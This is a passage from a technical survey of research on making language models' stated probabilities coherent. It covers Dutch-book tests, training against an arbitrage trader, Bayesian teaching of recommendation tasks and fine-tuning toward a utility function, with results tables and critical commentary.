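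The guaranteed profit fell when the prompt listed how many of the 60 returns lay in each bin. It rose sharply when the prompt instead instructed the model to count them itself and use the proportions as starting estimates. A likely reason is that a list provides the same numbers in every session, while a model that counts for itself can miscount differently each time. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline raised it much more.

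### Asking all the questions together

When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in a single prompt, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero, about what rounding would produce. Pairing each event with its complement also helped, but pairing events that were more loosely connected logically made the answers less coherent.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found much the same with questions about politics, economics and other news. For almost every combination of model and rule tested, more than half of the sets of related questions allowed a Dutch book when they asked each question in a separate chat. When they asked the related questions in one dialogue, the share dropped to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

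These models can evidently apply the rules of probability when they are given all the related questions at once. Randomness is not the main problem either. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of the questions, but its answers to separate questions were inconsistent with each other, and averaging the runs improved coherence only modestly.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models lack a persistent common representation from which to answer separate questions. Another possibility is that a model has a single estimate of how the stock will behave but distorts it slightly differently for each question, depending on the wording and the rest of the prompt. The joint answers cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a model that sees all 14 events can make its answers coherent by choosing four probabilities that sum to 1 and adding them as required. It could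 choose those probabilities on the spot.

A better test would divide the 14 events between two sessions and compute the profit over all the answers. A model could not use arithmetic within each session to make its answers coherent across both, so a low profit would suggest that both sessions drew on the same estimate. Kotawala ran a similar test with Claude Haiku 4.5, combining forecasts from four separate runs after making each run coherent by itself. The combined forecasts were still incoherent, and their average distances from coherence were 22% to 60% of those for four different models. Sampling noise does not seem to be the cause, since contradictions remained in a control without random sampling and grew on negations and disjunctions. The runs therefore probably did not all share the same underlying distribution.

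Showing a model the rule does not make the answers coherent if the model controls only one of them. In another of Kotawala's experiments, each model forecast the probability of one of several alternatives. The models were then told the other alternatives, the other models' forecasts and the rule that the probabilities must sum to 1. The average distance from coherence fell from 0.52 to 0.30. The models revised their forecasts at the same time, so none could adjust for the others' changes. GPT-OSS-120B avoided this problem because it wrote all 14 numbers itself.

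The questions behind a Dutch-book penalty therefore need to go to the model separately during training. If a capable model sees them together, its penalty will already be close to zero, so it will learn almost nothing and its answers in separate sessions won't change. Andrews and Sarkar hope that training can teach a model to think through related events unprompted before it answers a single question, and they suggest using the linear program to compute the reward for a whole set of answers. Matta, Naphade and Zou had already trained a model with a penalty of this kind in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*.

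## Training a model against a trader that bets on its contradictions

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy trains a model to answer factual questions while a trader bets against its stated probabilities. The model's loss grows with the profit the trader can guarantee. Dragonevskiy tested this method, called Arbitr, on open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, training only low-rank adapters. These models are small by current standards, but most of the experiments used several training runs and included tests on rules or wordings absent from training.

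### Why the trader sees only a few claims at once

The number of outcomes in the linear program for guaranteed profit can double with each added claim. Good software can avoid listing them all, but no known method is fast in every case.

Finger (2019) explains why in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*. If every stated probability is 1, the set is coherent exactly when all the claims can be true together. Deciding this for arbitrary logical formulas is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but no known algorithm always finds one in polynomial time. Checking coherence includes this problem as a special case, so it is at least as hard. It is also NP-complete, because any $k$ coherent probabilities fit some distribution over at most $k+1$ outcomes, and a distribution that short is easy to check.

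Dragonevskiy therefore limits how many claims the trader can combine. A trader limited to two claims can bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two wordings. Betting on violations of conjunction or transitivity takes three claims. Raising the limit makes the test stricter. In Dragonevskiy's account, a model understands a word better the less such a trader can earn from claims that use it.

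Finger gives an example of a contradiction that a trader can miss if it can bet on only a limited number of claims at once. A doctor believes that patients with a certain disease always have at least two of three genes, and studies find each gene in 60% of patients. That makes six claims: "gene 1 or gene 2", "gene 1 or gene 3" and "gene 2 or gene 3" each have probability 1, and each gene has probability 0.6. If every patient has at least two of the genes, the three frequencies must sum to at least 2, but they sum to 1.8. Any five of the six claims are coherent. For example, if the third gene's frequency were left out, it could be 80%, which would bring the sum to 2. A trader therefore needs to bet on all six claims to guarantee a profit, which is about 0.033 per unit staked.

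The idea of judging beliefs by whether limited traders can exploit them goes back at least to *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which limits the traders' computing time instead. Roughly, no polynomial-time trading strategy should earn unlimited profits while risking a finite amount. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets this standard, but they describe it as impractical. Dragonevskiy's limit is cruder and much easier to use in training. A generator writes the claims from templates, so the logical relations within each small set are known from the start.

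### Why a perfect text predictor contradicts itself

Pres and colleagues point out that the ordinary training objective has no term that compares two answers. Dragonevskiy proves that even a model that predicts text perfectly will give the same claim different probabilities in different contexts, because the style of a text carries information about its author.

Suppose half of all authors believe a claim and half reject it. Believers write formally 60% of the time, and the others 40% of the time. Then 60% of the formal texts will affirm the claim, but only 40% of the informal ones. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, so a perfect predictor assigns the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal opening and 0.4 after an informal one. A model that assigned 0.5 in both cases would be consistent, but its average loss would be 0.693 instead of 0.673.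 Pretraining therefore pushes the model away from the consistent answer.

A trader can buy the claim at 0.4 in one context and sell it at 0.6 in the other, which earns 0.2 whether or not the claim is true. That takes two bets of one unit each, so the guaranteed profit is 0.1 per unit staked. (Dragonevskiy's theorem gives the full gap as the profit and omits the halving, although the training loss includes it.)

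*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) had demonstrated the mechanism on a small scale by training a small network on 10,000 documents from an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of propositions, others believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. The documents didn't state their author's type, but the network learned to infer it. After five propositions, a simple classifier could read the type from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. The documents the network generated were split roughly equally among the three types. Andreas argues that there is no reason to expect such a model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition, since only the authors it imitates have beliefs.

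The answers 0.6 and 0.4 may therefore not be a contradiction, because each correctly predicts what someone who writes in that style will say next. They contradict each other only if a user reads them as the model's own probability that the claim is true. Even then, a coherent reasoner could give two different probabilities if the style were evidence about the claim. But when a researcher chooses the wording, it is no evidence about how long a river is, so the model's answer should not depend on it.

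The theorem concerns pretraining, and the further training that chat models receive could remove the effect, but it has evidently not removed all of it. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) placed real conversations between people and chatbots before yes/no questions whose answers should not depend on the user, such as whether a given symptom calls for medical attention. The answers of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B varied with the user's gender and ethnicity, in some fields on more than half of the questions. That share counts every statistically significant shift in the probability of "yes", however small, and the conversations may have differed in subject as well as style. The results are still good evidence that earlier text about something else can change the answer to a factual question.

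### Finding contradictions worth training on

Before training, Dragonevskiy measured how much a trader could earn from four instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3-3B. The generator produced 600 small sets of related claims, some about invented entities and some about real capitals, mountains and rivers. The main rules relating the claims were negation, paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity. The models answered each question as yes/no in Russian, as true/false in English and as a numbered choice in Russian.

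Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model. The medians ranged from 0.000 to 0.024. Dragonevskiy accepted that the project had failed on this measure, but examined the results in more detail and found that the median had hidden large contradictions. A model that is certain of every claim automatically satisfies paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity, so those sets pulled the median down. For negation, where the guaranteed profit can't exceed 0.5, the smallest Qwen model's median on the Russian yes/no questions was 0.472. It typically gave a claim and its negation probabilities that were both near 1 or both near 0.

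The models also gave the same claim different probabilities in the Russian yes/no and English true/false formats. The average profit from betting on that difference was 0.151 for the 1.5B Qwen model, 0.021 for the 3B and 0.064 for the 7B, so it didn't fall steadily with size. The 7B model's contradictions were concentrated in a few subjects. Its median violation on negations and paraphrases was almost zero for claims about capitals and about who is older, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. Dragonevskiy suggests that the model contradicts itself where it doesn't know the answer.

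These figures depend on how one measures the model's probabilities. Dragonevskiy measured how likely each possible answer was to be the first token of the reply (a token is a word or part of a word), which caused several problems. One answer option, a Cyrillic letter, was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". This inverted some answers, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the whole first run. The numbered-choice answers barely correlated with those in the other two formats, so the later analysis left them out. Bets across formats revealed these faults, which a simple check on the total probability of the valid answers did not detect.

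More generally, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first tokens badly misrepresented instruction-tuned models' full written answers to multiple-choice questions. A model that Arbitr has made coherent in its first-token probabilities could still contradict itself in its written replies, and Dragonevskiy didn't test for that.

### The loss, and what happened without an anchor

The training loss in its full form is

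$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \text{profit} + \mu\,(p-t)^2.$$

The task term is the cross-entropy on real facts with known answers. The profit term averages the trader's best result on two kinds of pair:

$$\frac{|p(A)+p(\text{not }A)-1|}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|p_1(A)-p_2(A)|}{2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities in the Russian and English formats. For these pairs the formula already gives the best possible bet, so no separate trading program is needed. The last term is the anchor. It compares the model's probability $p$ with the truth $t$, which is 1 or 0, on those claims in the trader's pairs whose truth is known.

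Dragonevskiy first left out the anchor and set $\lambda$ to 1. This experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 1,000 steps in four separate runs, with four control runs that used the same data but only the task term. All the tests used claims not in the training data.

| | Untrained | Task only | Task and trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violation (median) | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Profit between formats (mean) | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
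| Transitivity violation (mean, untrained rule) | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Conjunction violation (mean, untrained rule) | 0.070 | 0.118 | 0.069 |
| Accuracy on facts | 0.553 | 0.862 | 0.789 |
| Accuracy on transitive chains | 0.720 | 0.950 | 0.704 |

The last row covers questions that state a chain of comparisons in the prompt and ask what follows. The averages in the trader column hide differences between the four runs. In one run, the model handled negation almost perfectly and was about as accurate as the controls. In two, it became coherent by becoming less accurate, and its accuracy on the chains fell to chance.

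Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, every probability settled at 0.5. In the other, the probabilities were extreme and consistent with one another but had little to do with which claims were true. The profit terms allow both because, like other consistency losses, they do not depend on which claims are true. A confidence term like the one Burns and colleagues added to their probe would prevent only the first kind and might encourage the second. The second kind fits Farquhar and colleagues' objection that arbitrary features can satisfy a negation rule.

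The task term tied the models' answers to known facts only on the task questions, so it did not prevent the collapse. The penalty applied to a separate set of claims, where any consistent answers would satisfy it.

### The same collapse under majority voting

Training that rewards a model for agreeing with itself has failed in similar ways on maths and science problems. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the majority. At first, accuracy on new problems rose about as quickly as it did with rewards for correct answers. When the model trained on one large set of problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model's agreement with itself jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final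 answer to every problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-3B converged towards a single output on science questions after about 500 steps of majority-vote training.

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) work out when this happens in a simplified model of training on one problem. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a second term of strength $c$ pulls all $n$ possible answers towards equal probability. If $c$ is below $1/n$, training almost always concentrates on whichever answer was most probable at the start. If $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, all answers end up equally probable. For ten answers, these limits are 0.1 and about 0.28, and between them the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

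The extremes resemble Dragonevskiy's two kinds of collapse, but the causes differ because rewarding agreement between samples pushes a model towards certainty and the trader's penalty does not. Hwang and Hwang also prove that a term that treats all answers alike can never change which answer is most probable. It can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but training needs information about the truth to make that answer the most probable.

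### Adding the anchor

Dragonevskiy's next experiment added the anchor, with $\mu$ at 0.5, and lowered $\lambda$ to 0.3. The anchor pulled the probability of a true claim towards 1 and that of its negation towards 0. Claims about invented entities had no anchor, because there is no truth about them to learn. The experiment had ten runs with the trader and ten controls, plus four runs with $\lambda$ back at 1.

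| | Untrained | Task only | Trader and anchor, $\lambda$ = 0.3 | Trader and anchor, $\lambda$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 | 0.0003 |
| Profit between formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 | 0.058 |
| Transitivity violation (mean, untrained rule) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 | 0.0018 |
| Accuracy on facts | 0.553 | 0.832 | 0.848 | 0.850 |
| Accuracy on transitive chains | 0.730 | 0.940 | 0.914 | 0.951 |

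In the control runs, the sum of the probabilities for a claim and its negation differed from 1 by a median of 0.56. With the trader and anchor, the median difference was 0.003. The average gap between the two formats fell from 23 percentage points to about 8. The model was slightly more accurate on facts than the control, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. Eight of the ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability. Of the other two, one got clearly worse and one had an accuracy of 0.840 on the chains, just below the required 0.85.

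The anchor probably did much to prevent collapse, but it wasn't the only change. In this experiment Dragonevskiy also saved the model every 200 steps and kept the version with the best combined score for accuracy, negation and agreement between formats on a separate set of questions. If a run drifted into uninformative answers late in training, this selection could recover a version from before the drift. The runs with $\lambda$ at 1 rule out the weaker penalty as the reason the others didn't collapse, but they used the same selection. Repeating the experiment with the selection and no anchor would show whether the anchor was necessary.

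### From trained pairs to untrained rules

After training, the model violated negation less often on claims it had not seen, so it did more than memorise the training pairs. But the new claims came from the same families of templates, which makes this the weakest of the tests for generalisation. Agreement between the two formats doesn't test whether the model can handle new wording either, because it trained on both.

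Dragonevskiy tested a new wording by replacing the Russian phrase for "it is not the case that" with the one for "it is false that". The trained Qwen models no longer existed, so the test used Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Dragonevskiy had trained it in the same way in six runs, which reproduced the main results. Profit between formats was half that of the control, and accuracy on facts was slightly higher. On the new phrase, the median violation was 0.0052 for the trained model and 0.126 for the control. The trained model's median on the original phrase was 0.0000076, so the new wording made the violation almost 700 times larger. It was still tiny in absolute terms, since the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by about one percentage point.

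This is good evidence that the model had not merely learned to react to one string of words. But the test covered only one alternative phrase, and both phrases put the negation in front of an otherwise unchanged sentence. A model could handle both and still fail on "the Elbe is not longer than the Rhine".

The medians also make the training look more complete than it was. On the trained phrase, Phi-3.5's mean violation fell from 0.221 to 0.076. Since no pair can have a violation above 0.5, at least 15% of the pairs must still have contained some contradiction, even though the median rounds to zero.

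Transitivity is a proper held-out rule, since the training never penalised violations of it and neither of the trained rules implies it. If a model gives 0.9 to "A is higher than B" and 0.8 to "B is higher than C", it must give at least 0.7 to "A is higher than C". If it gives only 0.4, the trader can guarantee a profit of 0.1, a third of the shortfall. The average profit was 0.0036 before training and 0.0015 after, and Dragonevskiy reports transfer in all ten runs. But a profit of 0.0036 corresponds to an average shortfall of about one percentage point, so there was very little incoherence to correct.

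The difference from the control is much larger, because training on facts alone raised the violation to 0.020. The trader mainly prevented damage that ordinary fine-tuning would have done. Dragonevskiy had expected no effect on rules that need three claims, and suggests that penalizing incoherent pairs also makes larger sets of claims more coherent when they share wording with those pairs, such as "higher than". That is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training on some relations and checking transitivity on others. The trained model was no more accurate than the control on the transitive chains, so the accuracy figures show no sign of better reasoning about order.

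Conjunction started with far more room for improvement, but in the experiment without the anchor, the average violation only fell from 0.070 to 0.069 during training. In the control it rose to 0.118, which again suggests that the trader prevented some damage. The results of the experiment with the anchor do not include conjunction. Training against the trader at least did not make the model much less consistent on conjunctions, as the negation correction of Paleka and colleagues did to forecasts.

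### What the trader adds to the anchor

The anchor gives the model the right answer for a claim and for its negation, which might be enough to make the answers consistent without any trader. To find out, Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B again with the task term and the anchor alone:

| | Task only | Task and anchor | Task, anchor and trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violation (median) | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
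| Profit between formats (mean) | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The anchor alone more than halved the negation violation, and the trader removed nearly all of the rest. The anchor didn't reduce the disagreement between formats at all, possibly because labels make the two formats agree only where the model has learned the fact. On unfamiliar claims, it may still guess differently in Russian and English. The trader penalises this difference whether or not anyone knows the answer, including on invented claims.

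Without an anchor, the runs reached a negation violation of 0.003 and a profit between formats of 0.043, nearly as low as with one. The trader's penalty therefore produced most of the coherence, and the anchor's labels probably served mainly to keep the coherent answers informative. Of the experiments covered so far, this one separates the two effects most clearly.

Dragonevskiy also compared training with the simplest alternative, leaving the model unchanged and moving its probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. This correction raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. The theorem of Predd and colleagues doesn't rule out this drop, because it concerns squared error, while accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 an answer falls. If the model gives a true claim 0.6 in one wording and 0.3 in the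 other, the correction moves both to 0.45, and the one correct answer becomes wrong.

### A trader that has to find its own bets

All of these runs gave the program the pairs of related claims. Ordinary text doesn't mark such pairs, so a trader would have to find them. Dragonevskiy tested a simpler version of this task by replacing the formula with a small neural network that divided its stake among eight pairs of claims. Four pairs were genuine, and four were decoys that only looked related, such as a claim paired with the negation of a different claim. The two claims in a decoy can be true or false independently, so no bet on them guarantees a profit.

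The network's inputs were the model's probabilities and a few surface features, such as whether a claim contained a negation and how many words the two claims shared. It learned to put about 75% of its stake on genuine pairs, up from 50% at the start. The Qwen model trained against it became as coherent as before, with a negation violation of 0.000 and a profit between formats of 0.041, and its accuracy on facts was 83.6%. Its accuracy on the transitive chains was 73.5%, about the same as without training, whereas the other runs had improved it.

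Dragonevskiy takes this as a sign that the method could work on free text, but the evidence is thin. A claim and its negation from the same template share nearly all their words, while the two different claims in a decoy share fewer, so the network may have needed to do little more than count shared words. In free text, contradictory sentences can have almost no words in common, such as "the firm went bankrupt in May" and "the company was solvent all year."

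### Larger models and extreme confidence

The training was less reliable with Qwen2.5-7B. The negation violation fell from 0.118 to 0.000, and the profit between formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030. But in one of the four runs, accuracy on facts dropped to 51.3%, close to guessing, and another run narrowly missed the stability standard. Dragonevskiy then did two runs with a lower $\lambda$ of 0.15 and two with a higher $\mu$ of 0.8. All four new runs were healthy, with 76% to 80% accuracy on facts.

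Dragonevskiy concludes that the settings need adjusting for each model size, but notes that two runs per setting are too few for a quantitative claim. They are too few even to show that the adjustment helped. If one run in four collapses under the old settings, four runs will all avoid collapse by chance about 32% of the time.

The 7B model's results also raised a doubt about the measure itself. Dragonevskiy measured how far the untrained models' probabilities were from 0.5, on a scale where 0.5 scores 0 and complete certainty scores 1. (A probability of 0.9 scores 0.53.) The 1.5B model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The 7B model scored close to 1 almost everywhere, and even its 10th percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the rule. At least part of its near-zero median violation came from being nearly certain of everything, whether or not it had grounds to be, so the low violation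 is not clear evidence that larger models are more coherent.

The Qwen models' overconfidence may not be due to their size. SmolLM3-3B was much more confident about real things than about invented ones, as it should be, and Dragonevskiy suspects that the Qwen models' later training made them overconfident. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) lends this some support, finding that open models were more overconfident after instruction tuning than before it in every language tested.

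The anchor penalizes confident mistakes on claims whose truth is known. It does nothing about claims on invented entities, for which 0.5 would be the honest answer, and the trader does not penalize certainty as long as the negation gets the opposite answer. Dragonevskiy proposes letting the model quote two prices for each claim, one for buying and one for selling, so that a wide gap between them would express ignorance. None of the experiments has tested this yet.

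## Learning coherence from examples instead of penalties

Arbitr's trader penalises inconsistent answers. Developers can instead train the model to imitate answers from a coherent source, such as a program that applies Bayes' rule.

### What a coherent teacher guarantees

If every training answer comes from one ranking or one probability distribution, a model can match them all consistently by reproducing that ranking or distribution. This may be impossible with human labels, because they can contain cycles.

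A student is nearly coherent wherever it closely imitates a coherent teacher. The profit a bettor can guarantee against a forecaster equals the distance from its forecasts to the nearest coherent ones, so a student that stays within 0.02 of a coherent teacher on every event can be forced to lose at most 0.02 per unit staked on those events. Similarly, if a judge agrees with the teacher's ranking on 99% of pairs, at most 3% of triples can contain a cycle, because each triple has three pairs and a cycle requires the judge to disagree with the teacher on at least one of them.

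These bounds don't cover questions on which the student hasn't been compared with the teacher. Many ways of answering fit any finite set of examples, and most of them are inconsistent on other questions. The LoCo model trained only on implication still gave a statement and its negation the same answer, even though its training labels never contradicted one another.

Imitation also constrains a model more than coherence requires. A Dutch-book penalty allows any coherent distribution, but a student model learns its teacher's particular distribution, whether or not it suits the task.

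### Fifteen consistent authors

Betz and Richardson (2023) report an early experiment in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*. They trained small T5 models from scratch on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which we can read as "before" and "after". Every sentence has the form "a before b" or "a after b".

Betz and Richardson simulated 15 authors for each of 60 collections of texts. Each author ordered some of the names and never contradicted that order. The authors in a collection shared the ordering of between 5% and 75% of the names, and each ordered further names at random. Their texts often spelled out inferences, such as "a before b, b before c, a before c".

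To find out what a model believed, Betz and Richardson hid the relation between two names and read off the probability the model gave to "before". Placing other sentences in front of the question gave a conditional belief. They then scored the beliefs against several rules, including these:

- **Complement:** the probabilities of "a before b" and "a after b" sum to 1.
- **Commutation:** a belief stays the same when the sentences in front of the question change places.
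- **Multiplication:** $P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$, since both sides equal the probability that X and Y are both true.
- **Transitivity:** the probability of "a before c" is at least the product of the probabilities of "a before b" and "b before c".

For the first three, the score is the average squared gap between the two sides over 1,024 random examples. The models passed the complement test from the start. It is easier than it looks because both probabilities come from the same blank, so they sum to 1 as long as the model assigns no probability to any other word there.

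They did worse on the other rules. Some models failed more than 15% of the transitivity tests, although no author had written an inconsistent text. An earlier paper by Betz and Richardson, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022), explains why. The model learns each sentence separately, and its belief in a sentence reflects the share of authors who assert it.

As with Li and colleagues' transitivity loss, probabilities can break the product rule and still be coherent. If three authors order the names a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, the shares for "a before b", "b before c" and "a before c" are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The first two multiply to 4/9, which is more than 1/3, yet picking one of the three authors at random gives exactly these probabilities.

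Real incoherence can arise from authors who are each coherent if they leave names out, as they did in the experiment. If only the first author compares a with b, only the second compares b with c, and only the third compares a with c, the shares can be 1, 1 and 0, which no probability distribution allows.

### Training on the model's own inferences

Betz and Richardson then trained each model for 300 steps on text it generated itself. At each step, they prompted the model with sentences in which it had high confidence and had it continue the text. They kept sentences from the quarter of the texts to which the model assigned the highest probability, hid the relations and trained the model to fill them in. For every ten of these sentences, they added four from the original authors.

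Training a model on sentences it generates could repair transitivity. A model that rates "a before b" and "b before c" as probably true but "a before c" as doubtful may still write the third sentence after the first two, because the texts it learned from follow that pattern. Training on the third sentence then makes the model rate it as more likely to be true.

Transitivity violations became rarer, and the multiplication and commutation scores improved, although the training objective had no term for any of them. In the 2022 paper, the models' beliefs also became more informative as they became more coherent, so the models did not simply move their probabilities toward 0.5.

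A model that ignored the sentences before the question would satisfy commutation and multiplication perfectly. These models did use them, since premises that implied a sentence nearly always raised the belief in it. A coherent reasoner who accepts "a before b" and "b before c" also has to accept "a before c", however unlikely it seemed before. But when a model had strongly disbelieved the implied sentence, its belief often stayed well below 1, and self-training did not improve the average score for this. Betz and Richardson reply that the rule does not apply to sentences with probability zero, which is a weak defense because the probabilities were only close to zero.

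### Adding a fact that contradicts old beliefs

In the last phase, the models had to learn a sentence that contradicted something all 15 authors agreed on. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of every other sentence should equal its old probability conditional on the evidence.

When self-training continued with the new sentence in a fifth of the prompts, the models came to believe it fully, and their scores on the probability rules did not get significantly worse. In the collections where authors could compare any two names they had ordered, transitivity violations became more frequent but smaller on average. Other beliefs moved towards the values that Bayes' rule prescribes but did not reach them, and the conditional beliefs moved too, although they should have stayed fixed. The same model could react very differently to similar evidence.

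Without self-training, models trained on the new sentence alone became much less coherent. When they were also trained on a sample of their old beliefs, their probabilities moved to 0.5 and their transitivity scores became more than four times as bad. Writing out fresh consequences therefore seems to have been essential. The result covers one artificial language in which all sentences are about order, so it gives little reason to expect the same from a model trained on English.

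### Imitating an ideal guesser

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a single coherent teacher. A simulated user chooses among three flights in each of five rounds, and the model has to recommend the flight the user will want. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has one of five attitudes to each feature, from a strong preference for low values to a strong preference for high ones. There are 5<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to all four features.

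The teacher, the Bayesian Assistant, starts by giving all 624 users equal probability. The simulated users always choose the flight that suits them best, so each choice rules out every user who would have chosen differently. The assistant then gives the remaining users equal probability and recommends the flight with the highest average value to them.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on ten conversations per user. One version of each model learned to repeat the assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds. Another learned the correct answers. On flights the models had not seen, the accuracy after one round and after five rounds was, in per cent:

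| Training | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 → 37 | 36 → 38 | 37 → 37 |
| Correct answers | 50 → 61 | 48 → 62 | 43 → 53 |
| Assistant's guesses | 57 → 76 | 57 → 75 | 55 → 68 |

Random choice would score 33%, and the assistant itself went from 58% to 81%. People who took the model's place reached 47%.

Training on the assistant's guesses, including its mistakes, works better than training on correct answers because the guesses depend only on what the conversation contains. The correct answer also depends on preferences the conversation has not yet revealed, so two similar conversations can have different labels. With unlimited data, training on correct answers should average out these differences and teach Bayesian prediction too, but here the model had only 6,240 conversations.

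### From flights to hotels and shirts

Qiu and colleagues tested the same models, without further training, on hotel recommendations and on shopping for real products, where a user might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Each cell gives the final accuracy in per cent with no training, with correct answers and with the assistant's guesses:

| Model | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
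| Gemma 2 9B | 37 / 61 / 76 | 37 / 53 / 66 | 54 / 61 / 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 / 62 / 75 | 41 / 56 / 65 | 59 / 63 / 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 / 53 / 68 | 36 / 48 / 59 | 43 / 66 / 69 |

This is substantial transfer to new subjects. The shopping result matters most, because an ideal Bayesian assistant is hard to write for a task with so many possible preferences. Still, all three tasks have the same form, in which a user with fixed preferences makes a series of choices and the model predicts the next one. The scores also measure only accuracy, not whether the model's probabilities for hotels or shirts are coherent, and no one has tested these models on negations or conjunctions.

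With 500 human users, the teacher's assumptions mattered more. People tend to prefer cheap flights, and the untrained models did well early on, probably because their initial predictions already reflected this. The teacher started by treating all preferences as equally likely. Models it taught consistently did better than those trained on correct answers, but only some did better than their untrained versions.

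Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to rate a user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, then used the assistant's procedure to compute recommendations from those ratings. These recommendations were generally more accurate than the ones the models gave directly, so the models' ratings and direct recommendations did not fully agree, even for the same user.

### Whether the recommendations come from beliefs

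Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked inside these models to see whether they track a user's preferences and use those estimates. The Gemma model taught by the assistant chose the same flight as the assistant in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the Gemma model trained on correct answers. Probes could read estimates of the user's preferences from both models' activations, more accurately for the model taught by the assistant.

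To test whether the models used these estimates, Tsvilodub and colleagues overwrote part of the activations with a pattern typical of a particular kind of user, such as one who wants low prices. The recommendation should change exactly when the assistant's would. The model taught by the assistant got this right 77% of the time, and the other model 52%, which is about chance. Both scores give equal weight to cases that called for a change and cases that did not.

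They also applied the assistant's formula to the preferences that the probes had extracted. For the model taught by the assistant, this raised agreement with the assistant only from 84% to 86%, so the model's own recommendations already used nearly all the information the probe could find. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so that model encoded information that its recommendations did not use.

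Changing the order of the earlier rounds did not significantly affect how often either model agreed with the assistant. This does not establish order invariance, because a model could recommend different flights after the rounds were reordered and still agree equally often. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model taught by the assistant is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. Its estimates are imperfect, and the researchers had to alter activations across many words and eight layers to change its recommendations. Even so, these interventions are better evidence that a shared estimate underlies the answers than any of the accuracy scores.

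### Giving a model a utility function

A teacher can also supply consistent preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between portfolios described by their expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in per cent. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B towards the utility function

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2),$$

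where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger aversion to risk. Take a safe portfolio with a return of 5% and a deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 50%. At $\beta = 0.0045$ their values are about 4.4 and 0.1, so the model should choose the safe one. At $\beta = 0.0001$ they are about 5.0 and 11.7, and it should choose the risky one.

The training target for the log-odds of A over B was a constant times $V_A - V_B$. Since all targets came from one utility function, they contained no cycles and did not depend on which portfolio came first. On new pairs of portfolios, the two fine-tuned models behaved as if $\beta$ were 0.00456 and 0.000087. (Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. By their own standard errors, both lie more than three standard errors away, though the misses are small in practice.)

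These models did not learn from the utility function alone. Their training also penalised cycles, position bias and changes in the odds between A and B after the addition of a third portfolio worse than both. Buchanan and Foster had earlier trained versions without these penalties, which makes a comparison possible. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Identical portfolios | Transitivity | Irrelevant third option | Equivalent change in return |
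|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 4.2 points |
| Utility only, β = 0.0045 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.587 | 1.3 points |
| Utility only, β = 0.0001 | 0.606 | 1.000 | 0.355 | 2.1 points |
| With penalties, β = 0.0045 | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.800 | 0.6 points |
| With penalties, β = 0.0001 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.1 points |

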